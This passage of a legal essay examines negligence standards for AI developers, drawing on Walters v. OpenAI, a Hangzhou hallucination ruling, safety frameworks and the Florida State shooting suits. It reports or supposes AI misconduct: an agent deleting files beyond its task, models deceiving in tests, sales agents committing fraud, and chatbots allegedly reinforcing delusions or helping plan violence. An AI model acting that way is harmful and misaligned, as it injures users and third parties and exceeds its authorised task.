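Jurors also consider what the defendant knew. The Third Restatement treats unusual skill or knowledge as one of the circumstances to weigh in deciding whether someone acted as a reasonably careful person would. This qualifies Choi's example, in which the law holds a racing driver and a teenager to the same level of care. A racing driver who can tell from long experience that a tyre is about to burst has to stop, even though most motorists would have noticed nothing.

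The rule about superior knowledge could matter more to AI developers than the rule about custom, because the developer of a new model usually has test results that no outsider has seen. If the chatbot company had run a small internal experiment and found that its safeguards weakened over time, it could not defend itself by showing that its rivals did not know this. Awkwardly, a company that never runs the experiment is partly protected, because the family's lawyers have no such result to find. But jurors can still blame it for not knowing what a reasonable developer would have found out.

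Some commentators have suggested a stricter standard than ordinary prudence, holding AI developers to the "utmost care" that the law traditionally requires of innkeepers and common carriers such as railways. Choi doubts that anyone could say what extra precautions this would require, and warns that it could turn into strict liability. The chatbot case supports his doubt, because jurors who aren't sure whether a reasonable company would have tested two months of conversation won't find it any easier to decide what an exceptionally careful one would have done.

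### The medical exception

Doctors are the main exception to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. In most malpractice cases, the measure of care is what members of the profession in good standing ordinarily do, and Hurwitz and Lu explain that the patient typically needs an expert to testify about it. A doctor who did what competent colleagues do will win even if the jurors think competent doctors ought to do more. Choi adds that when the profession is divided, a doctor who follows a minority school of thought still meets the standard.

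Courts defer to doctors partly because jurors cannot easily judge a doctor's choice of treatment. Doctors also answer to a licensing board that can revoke their licenses, so lawsuits are not the only check on them.

If a court applied the medical rule to the chatbot company, the family would almost certainly lose. They would need an expert to testify that competent developers test long conversations, and no developer runs such tests.

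The best-known departure from the medical rule is the Washington Supreme Court's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had glaucoma, a disease in which pressure inside the eye damages the optic nerve. Her eye doctors did not measure the pressure until she was 32 and had already lost much of her sight. They argued that their profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one person in 25,000 under that age has glaucoma. The court accepted that this was normal practice but still held the doctors negligent, because the test was simple, fairly cheap and harmless. It decided the question itself rather than leaving it to a jury.

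The Hand formula helps explain the ruling. Suppose, with invented figures, that the test cost $10. Testing 25,000 young patients would cost $250,000 and find one case, and most jurors would think a person's sight is worth more than that. But this total leaves out false alarms. A separate opinion in *Helling v. Carey* mentioned that a high reading calls for further tests. If 1% of the healthy patients had high readings and the follow-up cost $200 each, the total would rise by about $50,000. That would not change the result here, but false alarms could change it with a less accurate test. A profession's custom may reflect what its members have learned about false alarms, which a court considering one injured patient can easily overlook.

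If the profession's own standard gave patients too little protection, the judge who wrote the separate opinion would have imposed liability without finding the doctors at fault.

Washington's legislature later passed a statute on the subject, but in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) the state's highest court held that reasonable prudence could still require more than the profession's usual practice. Few courts in other states have followed this approach. For AI developers, *Helling* suggests that even a rule that defers heavily to professional custom may not excuse omitting a cheap and harmless test.

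### Treating AI engineers as professionals

Choi thinks that courts may eventually have good reason to judge AI developers as they judge doctors. He argues that reasonable care works well as a standard when people broadly agree about good practice. Software developers have never agreed on how to write reliable software. They have split into factions, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer. AI practice is changing quickly and varies with the application, so he thinks courts should allow different approaches and require only that a developer follow an established one.

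This would still be a form of negligence law. Experts would have to describe the industry's practices in open court, where outsiders could learn about them. A developer would also remain liable for conduct that even a layperson could see is unacceptable. Choi notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and the non-profit Center for Internet Security have begun to compile lists of the worst cybersecurity practices, and he would like similar lists for AI.

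His support for the idea is conditional. His longer article on the subject, *AI Malpractice* (2024), favours strict liability for the near term, because society does not yet depend on AI as it depends on medicine or ordinary software. He would bring in the malpractice standard later, for questions on which experts still disagree. He sees some reason to expect agreement, because there are not many commercial developers and they use fairly similar methods. If they agree on good practice, he would have courts apply ordinary reasonable care.

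Chinmayi Sharma, another law professor, goes further in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. She traces many of the harms of AI to engineers who don't know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. She would require engineers to have a licence before building commercial AI products, and would have the profession write technical standards for each field of use and discipline its own members. She wants to move control over design from companies to engineers with a duty to the public.

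Neither proposal describes the industry as it is. AI engineers have no common course of training, and much of their practice is only a few years old. Hurwitz and Lu point out that the professional standard mostly applies to occupations that regulate themselves, and that computer science, unlike many other branches of engineering, doesn't require a licence. They compare AI engineers with the company representatives who attend operations to advise surgeons on medical devices. It is hard to justify holding these representatives to a doctor's standard, because they have no medical licence, but it is also hard to justify a lower one, because they are there for knowing more about the device than the surgeon does.

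Choi doesn't consider licensing essential. He accepts that it would keep out amateurs who release shoddy or malicious models, but also shrink the pool of workers at a time of international competition. He suggests admitting people already in the field based on their qualifications. Professionals would also need malpractice insurance, which nobody yet sells for AI work, so insurers would have to guess the price.

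A better objection is that three chatbot companies watching each other's release dates could settle on a low standard without ever discussing it, whereas medical custom comes from thousands of doctors in separate practices who have treated millions of patients. Hurwitz and Lu similarly argue that custom deserves respect when it reflects what an industry has learned over time, and a new industry hasn't learned much yet. Choi wants courts to defer to custom because experts disagree, but if they disagree enough, some expert will defend almost any practice.

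Professional status would not cover every safety decision, because engineers design the tests but executives often choose the release date. Under existing law, the company is liable for its employees' negligence at work, whichever employee made the mistake. Choi warns that a company might try to avoid this liability by giving work such as cleaning training data to independent contractors.

### Walters v. OpenAI

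A court in Georgia has judged an AI developer largely by the practice of its own industry. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun rights organisation had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT answered that it could not read documents online, but after several more attempts it invented a summary, describing a suit against Mark Walters, a radio host, for embezzling the organisation's money.

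Riehl sat on the organisation's board and had known Walters for more than ten years. He established within about an hour and a half that the story was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. According to his brief in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), the judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but in May 2025 the same court granted OpenAI summary judgment.

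According to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the court relied on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had no evidence of fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no harm. The court also held that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. He could not prove even negligence.

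Georgia measures negligence in defamation cases by what a reasonable publisher, using the skill and experience normal in its profession, would have done. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) quoted a Georgia appeal court's statement that the profession sets this standard "to a substantial degree", and that proof would normally come from an expert. This approach is much closer to the medical rule than to *The T.J. Hooper*.

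OpenAI's expert, Jules White, reported that every major language model available to the public can produce false statements and that no company had eliminated them. He wrote that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce them, partly by training its models on human feedback. He thought that predicting every such error was nearly impossible and that checking each answer in real time was not technically feasible. The court described White's evidence as showing "industry-leading" efforts. It also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. Walters offered no expert or other evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done.

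He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made things up. Judge Tracie Cason rejected this. In the order, which the law professor Eric Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, she reasoned that a developer would then be liable for any mistake "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which would be strict liability.

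She was right to reject Walters's argument, which would have made it careless to release any model that sometimes errs. Her reasoning doesn't rule out the narrower argument Ramakrishnan defends, that a release is careless if the remaining risk is too great for the benefits. A plaintiff who makes that argument has to prove how large the risk was, so the developer of a model that makes rare and mostly harmless errors would still win.

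The ruling is weak support for other developers. It comes from a state trial court and does not bind other courts. The judge could have decided for OpenAI on either of the other grounds without considering its care. The defamation rule she applied refers to a profession's skill, whereas someone with a physical injury would normally rely on the ordinary rule that a whole industry can be careless. Most importantly, the plaintiff did not rebut OpenAI's expert. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicide, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Those plaintiffs claim serious harm, and their lawyers have good reason to hire experts.

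Goldman thought the suit was hopeless but was uneasy about the use of industry practice. OpenAI is so dominant, he wrote, that it "essentially sets its own industry standard" and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies without its resources may not. He also expected expensive arguments over which companies belong to the industry, what their standards are, and whether the defendant should have adopted a less common technique that works better.

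His worry is fair, but it depends on which legal standard applies. If industry custom sets the standard, a leading company could test less and still meet it by being the best in the industry. Under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, being the best does not excuse the company, and its superior knowledge can count against it. The company in the chatbot example might have the most thorough short tests of the three and still lose.

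### A Chinese ruling on the same question

China's Hangzhou Internet Court has tied a developer's duty to industry practice more explicitly. It announced the ruling on December 29, 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. According to Song and Wu's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), whose title calls the case China's first over a generative AI "hallucination", a man asked a chatbot about applying to a university in June 2025, and it described a campus incorrectly. When he corrected it, it insisted that the campus existed and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After he showed it information from the university's website, it admitted the mistake and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

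The judges held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot make a legal commitment and the company had never authorised one. They classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the plaintiff had to prove fault.

The court divided the company's duty of care into three parts. The company had to screen strictly for content that the law prohibits, warn users prominently that answers could be wrong, and take the technical measures common in its industry to bring the reliability of its answers up to the market average. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, commented that the company must actually prevent illegal content but need only make a proper effort on accuracy. The company had posted prominent warnings and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them. The court found that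 this was enough and that the man had proved no loss. The false information had not affected his later decisions, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. Neither side appealed.

An average market level is a measure based on custom, and it has the weakness that Hand identified in the tug owners' defence. If every company does too little, the average will be too low. The judges reduced this problem by describing the duty as adjustable, so that it can rise as the technology improves, and by saying that services touching on health, counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements. The chatbot that talked to a lonely user every day for two months might well be such a service. CTILS notes that the case leaves open what a company must do if false or harmful answers lead to a death, particularly of a child or a mentally vulnerable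 person.

Xiao Wan, a senior judge of the court, defended the approach in a comment printed with Song and Wu's report. He thought strict liability could discourage innovation at this stage, and that repeated judgements about fault would let courts work out reasonable standards as the technology developed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, expects Chinese courts to rely increasingly on the government's rules for generative AI and on national standards for labelling and security.

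### Voluntary standards and company policies

American courts also use written standards to judge care, but mostly as evidence. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions on technologies from cars to medical devices and found that a defendant almost never wins simply because it complied with a standard, and rarely loses simply because it didn't. Their sample is fairly small, and they used ChatGPT to help with the research, but the result fits the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*.

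In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash, a federal judge in Florida let Tesla rely on an engineering society's classification of self-driving systems, under which Tesla's driver-assistance system needed constant human supervision. In 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

For AI, the most influential American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. This voluntary framework describes a process for organisations to identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. A developer that followed it can show the jury that it took an organised approach, but it cannot show that it tested enough just by having followed the framework. As Choi notes, NIST leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges that experts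 have not agreed on robust ways to measure the risks. All three chatbot companies could have followed the framework carefully and still tested only short exchanges.

The framework may be more useful to plaintiffs. Hurwitz and Lu expect many AI cases to be about whether the developer had any defensible safety process. A company with no record of who assessed a risk, or when, would find it hard to explain why it ignored free public guidance on doing so.

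The weight of a standard depends partly on who wrote it. Hurwitz and Lu describe a Wisconsin case with evidence that the committee behind a safety standard did not represent a broad cross-section of interested people. The largest AI developers support their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which aims to identify best practices for safety. A standard that came only from its members would be open to the same criticism, and Goldman's worry would apply directly.

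A standard's date also affects what it can help prove. Suppose that two years after the suicide, a standards body recommends testing long conversations. The family could offer the recommendation to show that the test was practical, because courts have accepted later standards for that purpose. They would have much more trouble using it to prove what the company should have known before release. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Mississippi case in which a standard published in 1975 could not, by itself, prove what engineers widely knew in 1974.

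Large AI developers also publish safety policies, which typically describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Courts treat a company's internal rules as relevant but not decisive. A company can cite its policy as evidence that it took safety seriously, but if it broke the policy and so increased the danger, the other side can use that as evidence of negligence. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Massachusetts prosecution, *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), in which a truck without a working reversing alarm struck and killed a police officer. The company's safety manual required the alarm.

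A published policy does not usually create a new legal duty. Plaintiffs sometimes argue that a company took on a duty by promising to follow a policy, but courts generally want proof that someone relied on the promise or that the company's conduct increased the risk. Standards can also affect the size of an award. Courts have often refused punitive damages against a company that complied with industry standards, because compliance suggests that the company did not consciously disregard the danger.

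These rules give a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the company's policy vague, since a company cannot break a promise it never made. But a vague policy is poor evidence of care, and statutes in California and New York now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. A specific promise can strengthen the case against a company. If the chatbot company's policy had promised to test extended conversations, its rivals' practice would be a weak defense, because the jurors would know that the company had considered the precaution worth taking and then released the chatbot without it.

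## Unfamiliar risks, misuse by others and the reach of the duty

A developer can follow good industry practice and still release a model that does something nobody at the company expected. Negligence law holds people liable only for foreseeable risks, meaning those a reasonable person in their position would have recognised at the time. With a new kind of system, the two sides in a lawsuit will often disagree about what the developer should have recognised, especially if a user caused the damage.

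### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Someone suing a developer has to show that it could have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred, but not the details of the accident. The usual illustration is a Scottish case, *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy stumbled over a lamp, which fell into the hole and caused an explosion that threw him in and burned him badly. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the men's employer liable because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might burn himself, even though the explosion was a freak event.

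Ignorance is no defence if a reasonable developer would have found the danger. The law treats the defendant as if it had known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. A company that skips an obvious test can therefore be liable for harm from a danger the test would have revealed.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. If "the model might hurt somebody" were enough, every accident would be foreseeable and the requirement would mean nothing, but no accident would be foreseeable if the developer had to predict the model's exact words. A sensible description, such as "the chatbot may reinforce a user's delusions," is specific enough to suggest a precaution. A company can test for that behavior and train the model against it.

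### Three versions of one accident

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that hospitals use to tidy their computer files, and the agent deletes a ward's medication records. A nurse who can't see that a patient has already had a drug gives him a second dose. It damages his kidneys, and he sues the company.

In one version of the story, the company's own safety report states that the agent deleted files outside its task in three of 1,000 test runs. The company cannot call the accident unforeseeable, because if its customers run the agent 100,000 times a month, it should have expected about 300 such deletions a month. It can still argue that it took reasonable precautions, but it will have to explain why the agent could delete hospital records without a person's approval.

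Ramakrishnan points out that a record of safety testing can help either side. The company can use it to show diligence, while the plaintiff can use it to show that the company knew of the danger, which may open the way to punitive damages. He reasons similarly about fraud. He thinks developers can readily foresee that an AI agent might cheat someone, because researchers have already observed leading models behaving deceptively in test environments. If the company had recorded only that AI agents sometimes make mistakes, the record would be of little use to either side.

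In another version, the company's testers never saw the agent delete a record. Three months after release, outside researchers discover that it does so when a folder's name resembles that of a temporary file. If the patient's accident happened before this discovery, the jurors have to decide whether reasonable testing would have revealed the fault, and the researchers' success doesn't settle that question. If one researcher found the fault in an afternoon, using ordinary folder names, the company will struggle to explain why its own staff did not. If hundreds of people searched for months, or used a technique invented after the release, the company has a good defence.

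If the accident happened after the researchers told the company, the dispute is about how quickly the company reacted. It could probably, within hours, change an agent that runs on its own servers. If it had published the weights, it could only post a warning and a corrected version and hope that the hospitals noticed. A company that gave outsiders no way to report faults could not easily excuse itself by saying that nobody had told it.

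In the last version, the agent deletes records only when it exchanges messages with another company's scheduling agent, which went on sale six months after release, so no test before release could have found the fault. English judges considered an undetectable danger in *Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954). A spinal anaesthetic had paralysed two men during minor operations in 1947. The hospital had stored the anaesthetic's glass ampoules in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The court found no negligence, because nobody in 1947 knew that this could happen. By 1951 a textbook had warned of the danger, and a hospital that stored its ampoules the same way after that would have been careless.

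The patient in the AI case might still win, for the same reason as the boy in Edinburgh. The company couldn't have foreseen the trouble with the scheduling agent, but it could easily have foreseen that an agent able to delete files might delete the wrong ones. Requiring a person to approve each deletion, or keeping deleted files recoverable for 30 days, would have protected the patient whatever the cause. The hospital in *Roe* had no reason to suspect its anaesthetic, so it had no such precaution to take. AI developers are in a weaker position, since they often acknowledge that their models can behave in ways they did not predict.

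When no test can find a danger, care consists mainly of precautions that work without anyone knowing the cause, such as limiting what the model can do without approval and how many people get it at first. Suppose a dangerous failure happens once in 100,000 runs. A thousand test runs before release would have only about a 1% chance of showing it. If 50 hospitals then used the agent 10,000 times each, the company could expect about five failures, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. If it sold the agent to everyone at once and customers ran it 100 million times before anybody recognised the pattern, it could expect about 1,000 failures.

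A limited release helps only if somebody is watching for failures, and it would not have revealed the fault with the scheduling agent, which didn't exist yet. To catch and stop that fault, the company would need to keep monitoring after the full release and be able to switch the agent off. Switching it off may disrupt hospitals that depend on it by then. A jury could reasonably expect a company to plan for withdrawal before its customers rely on the product.

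These precautions would not cover a kind of harm that nobody had imagined. A developer that had been careful in every other way would then have a good defence to a negligence claim, unless the victims could show that releasing the model at all was unreasonable. European product liability law has a comparable defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at the time.

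### Harm that someone else does

A negligence claim is usually harder to win when another person deliberately caused the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that is very good at teaching people to code. A beginner learns from it, then breaks into and empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay simply because its model made the theft possible.

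Judges sometimes reject such claims even under negligence law, by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. The Third Restatement gives the example of car dealers. Some customers will foreseeably drive badly, but courts have held that dealers have no duty to check whether a buyer has a driving licence. Selling cars is ordinary and useful, and judges don't want juries second-guessing every sale.

Some people in the AI industry would apply similar reasoning to all general-purpose models. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that only specific applications, not the underlying models, should give rise to liability. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers owe nothing for misuse indefensible, but he doesn't say exactly where their duty should stop. He accepts that courts may have to limit it, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer cannot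 foresee every misuse and an insurer cannot easily price the risk. He also doubts that a developer should pay when a university carelessly retrains a copy of the developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness.

Courts are more willing to recognise a duty when the thing being misused is exceptionally dangerous. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that an organisation holding anthrax must take care to stop someone from stealing it and using it to kill. A chatbot that answers everyday questions is much closer to a car than to anthrax, but a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would be closer to anthrax.

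Courts also consider what the defendant knew about the particular person. Someone who lends a car to a friend who is obviously drunk may be liable for the crash, under a rule called negligent entrustment. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in a San Francisco court, the plaintiff tries to apply this rule to a chatbot in her first claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says she reported a user to OpenAI, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action and left his account unrestricted. The police later arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If she can prove this, OpenAI will find it difficult to argue that it had no warning.

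### The Florida State University suits

The suits over the Florida State University shooting test the same rules, but they involve no such outside report. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six on the Tallahassee campus. Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of the shooting, pleaded not guilty. State authorities later disclosed that ChatGPT had given him information about guns, ammunition, and when and where he would find the most people, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

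The family of Tiru Chabba, one of those killed in the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026 on claims including gross negligence, products liability and failure to warn. Gold (2026) reported in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* that they allege Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages and that it accepted his views, elaborated on them and asked questions to keep him talking. They call this an "obvious and foreseeable risk of harm to the public".

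Two wounded students, Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins, also sued and asked for punitive damages. They say OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to pass conversations about imminent violence to human reviewers, but it failed to "connect the dots" in Ikner's case (WTXL, *FSU shooting victims sue OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT's alleged role*). In August another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

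OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesman told Gold that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and had not encouraged anything illegal. In September the company asked the federal court to dismiss one woman's suit. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports its argument that it could not have known about the shooter's plan and had no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped the attack. In October it sought to dismiss three suits, arguing, Field reported, that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information.

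OpenAI has a strong argument that it could not have known Ikner himself was dangerous, because the victims have not publicly pointed to anyone who reported him to the company, whereas Doe says she reported her stalker. Its argument that it could not have foreseen this kind of harm is weaker. If OpenAI built a system to send violent conversations to human reviewers, it must have expected some users to have such conversations. The plaintiffs' account of that safeguard is therefore some of their best evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

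Florida law may favour the broader view. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" that threatens others in general. The plaintiff does not have to show at that stage that the defendant could foresee the particular injury. But Florida treats the zone-of-risk question as part of duty, so the judge could still end the suits early.

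The result may also depend on which part of OpenAI's conduct the judge examines. People generally have no legal duty to warn strangers that somebody else is dangerous. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Users do confide in ChatGPT, but OpenAI is not their therapist, and it could not have identified the victims at Florida State. It is therefore difficult to claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody. The claim that it designed a chatbot that helped to plan an attack doesn't depend on a duty to rescue, because the company allegedly created that risk itself.

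OpenAI's point about public information matters more to causation. If Ikner could have found the same facts with a search engine, the victims will struggle to prove that ChatGPT's answers made the difference. They can reply that a search engine doesn't go along with a user's delusions for thousands of messages, which is presumably why the Chabba family's lawyers concentrated on how ChatGPT conducted the conversation. The public-information argument could hardly apply to the November 2026 suit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband.

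Seven families sued OpenAI over a later shooting, at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's staff had flagged the attacker's account internally, and Gold reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the community for not telling the authorities. This is much better evidence of knowledge than anything public in the Florida cases. But it does not help the Florida victims, because the Tumbler Ridge attack came ten months after theirs and cannot prove what OpenAI should have known in April 2025.

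Tiru Chabba's widow has also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on November 25 that OpenAI had moved to dismiss the amended suits, and no ruling had appeared by early December.

### What the courts have decided so far

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, is the closest precedent. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claims for negligence, products liability and wrongful death. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Setzer's mother had argued that the company failed to use reasonable care toward children, whose use of the chatbot was foreseeable. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented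 her, wrote in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the case concerned foreseeable harms that the defendants "had a legal duty to prevent". That describes the claim fairly, but Conway ruled only that it could proceed if the mother's allegations were true.

Conway also rejected the companies' free speech defence at that stage, finding that they had failed to explain why the Constitution protected the chatbot's words (Claims Journal, 2025). In July 2025 she refused to let them appeal immediately (*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). The case then settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

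The judge in Tallahassee can follow *Garcia* but doesn't have to, because it comes from a trial court in another federal district. The facts also differ. Setzer was a child who used the product, and he died by suicide. The people shot at Florida State had never dealt with OpenAI, and an adult allegedly chose to shoot them. The judge could accept that Character Technologies had a duty to its young users without accepting that OpenAI had a duty to everyone its users might attack.

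Two lawsuits in California also raise the distinction between harm to a user and harm to others. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause his estate's suit, arguing that it overlapped with hers. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

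Seeborg reasoned that the answer in one case might not settle the other. A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the defendant knew or should have known about the risk, he wrote, and that "may not be the same risk" for Soelberg's violence towards himself as for his violence towards his mother. A jury could decide, for example, that OpenAI should have known ChatGPT might encourage suicide but had no reason to expect it might lead to a killing.

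He was deciding where the cases should proceed, not whether OpenAI was liable, so his remark is not binding. It still illustrates the problem of describing the harm. The mother's estate has a weak claim if the risk is that ChatGPT encourages suicide, but both estates have a good claim if the risk is that it strengthens delusions, because a person who believes that his family is plotting against him may hurt them as well as himself. The broader description fits the alleged facts better, and a developer would use it in designing a safeguard, since the chatbot would have to recognise the delusion before it could identify the danger.

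Other courts have added little so far. In California, the order coordinating the state suits over ChatGPT also stayed further challenges to the plaintiffs' pleadings, so OpenAI could not immediately ask a judge there to rule that it owed no duty (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

### Lost money, distress and lost liberty

All these suits involve death or bodily injury. Negligence law seldom helps people who lose only money or suffer only distress, so if Setzer had survived with severe emotional trauma but no physical injury, his claim would have been much weaker. Ramakrishnan calls such cases a "remedial black hole", where almost everyone would think the victim deserved compensation but existing negligence law provides none.

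The rule on purely financial losses goes back at least to the 1920s. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock had damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the people who had hired the boat couldn't use it during repairs. The US Supreme Court denied them damages because the damaged property wasn't theirs. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's books, and a lender that relied on their approval lost its money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the accountants had no special relationship with it. The judges feared that one careless mistake could otherwise expose a firm to claims of unlimited size from an unlimited number of people.

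Courts allow people to recover damages for emotional injury in a few narrow exceptions. A parent who sees a car kill her child may be able to recover, as may someone the car nearly hit. Undertakers owe a duty to the dead person's family. But selling someone a product doesn't usually create such a duty. A New Jersey court denied damages to vegetarians after a restaurant mistakenly served them meat.

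Ramakrishnan gives the example of a sales agent built on an AI model. The user tells it to keep an online business profitable, and it defrauds a customer to do so. Even if the developer tested the model carelessly, the customer cannot recover from the developer, because it had no duty to protect her from a purely financial loss. The victims of the phishing agent in Weil's example would have the same problem, even if they could name a precaution that would have stopped the agent.

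He compares the fraudulent sales agent with a stock trader's trained parrot that escapes and starts saying clever things about the market. Someone who acts on them loses her savings, but nobody would expect the trader to pay. The two cases seem entirely different, yet existing law treats them alike. Similarly, if an AI security system in a shop wrongly locks a customer in on suspicion of theft, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer, because the law mostly protects people only from intentional false imprisonment.

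Other parts of tort law fill some of the gaps. Defamation law protects reputations, and in July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, to proceed with a suit against Google over false statements by its AI systems, including invented criminal convictions. The ruling is modest because Delaware requires a plaintiff at that stage only to allege facts that could conceivably be true, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains. A fraud victim has no equivalent claim against the developer, because fraud requires an intent to deceive and nobody at the company had one.

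### Borrowing duties from other laws

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do things that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did them. The customer could then sue over the sales agent's fraud, and the underage user of a sexually abusive chatbot could sue over the trauma. They would still have to prove that the developer was careless, although Ramakrishnan separately proposes a malfunction doctrine to make that easier.

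He prefers this to a general duty to avoid causing financial loss or distress, which would be too broad. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2025, some users grieved as if a friend had died, and a general duty not to cause distress might have let them sue. A programming teacher should not usually be liable when a former student uses the lessons to commit fraud.

He offers several arguments for the new duty. Developers have promised the United States and other governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. Judges have created new torts before, for example to protect privacy, when the old law did not match what most people thought was right. People dealing with an AI agent also depend on its developer's care, which they can't easily check. The developer, unlike the programming teacher, also made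 the agent that committed the fraud.

His best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). An investment bank's employee defrauded an outsider, who sued the bank for careless supervision. The loss was purely financial, as a dissenting judge pointed out, but New York's highest court let the claim go ahead because the bank knew, or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. A developer whose own tests had shown a model deceiving people would be in much the same position, while one whose tests had shown no deception would have a better argument that the case doesn't apply.

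The argument from promises is the weakest of these. The law normally enforces a promise made outside a contract only if somebody relied on it, and the customer had probably never heard of the developer's commitments. Ramakrishnan accepts that the customer could not easily show reliance, but argues that her government relied on the commitments on her behalf. That would stretch the existing rule considerably.

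Fraud is a harder problem because it requires a deliberate lie. If an AI sales agent falsely tells a customer that a roof has a ten-year guarantee, a court will have to decide whether the agent lied or made a mistake. Ramakrishnan thinks an AI agent has intentions in the relevant sense if it pursues ends in service of its goals, whether or not it is conscious. Even so, lawyers would have to reconstruct from records how the agent arrived at the false statement. Under his proposal, the customer could recover her losses only if the agent lied, even though a mistake would cost her the same amount.

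Liability could also be very large. A widely used agent might cheat a million people of $50 each, a loss of $50 million from a single flaw, and the judges in *Ultramares* worried about this sort of open-ended exposure. Ramakrishnan partly answers this worry by starting with victims who reasonably believed the agent, and he treats extending liability to people who were foolish to believe it as a harder question. The developer would also be liable only if it had been careless. These limits seem enough for fraud, where the victims are people the agent deceived.

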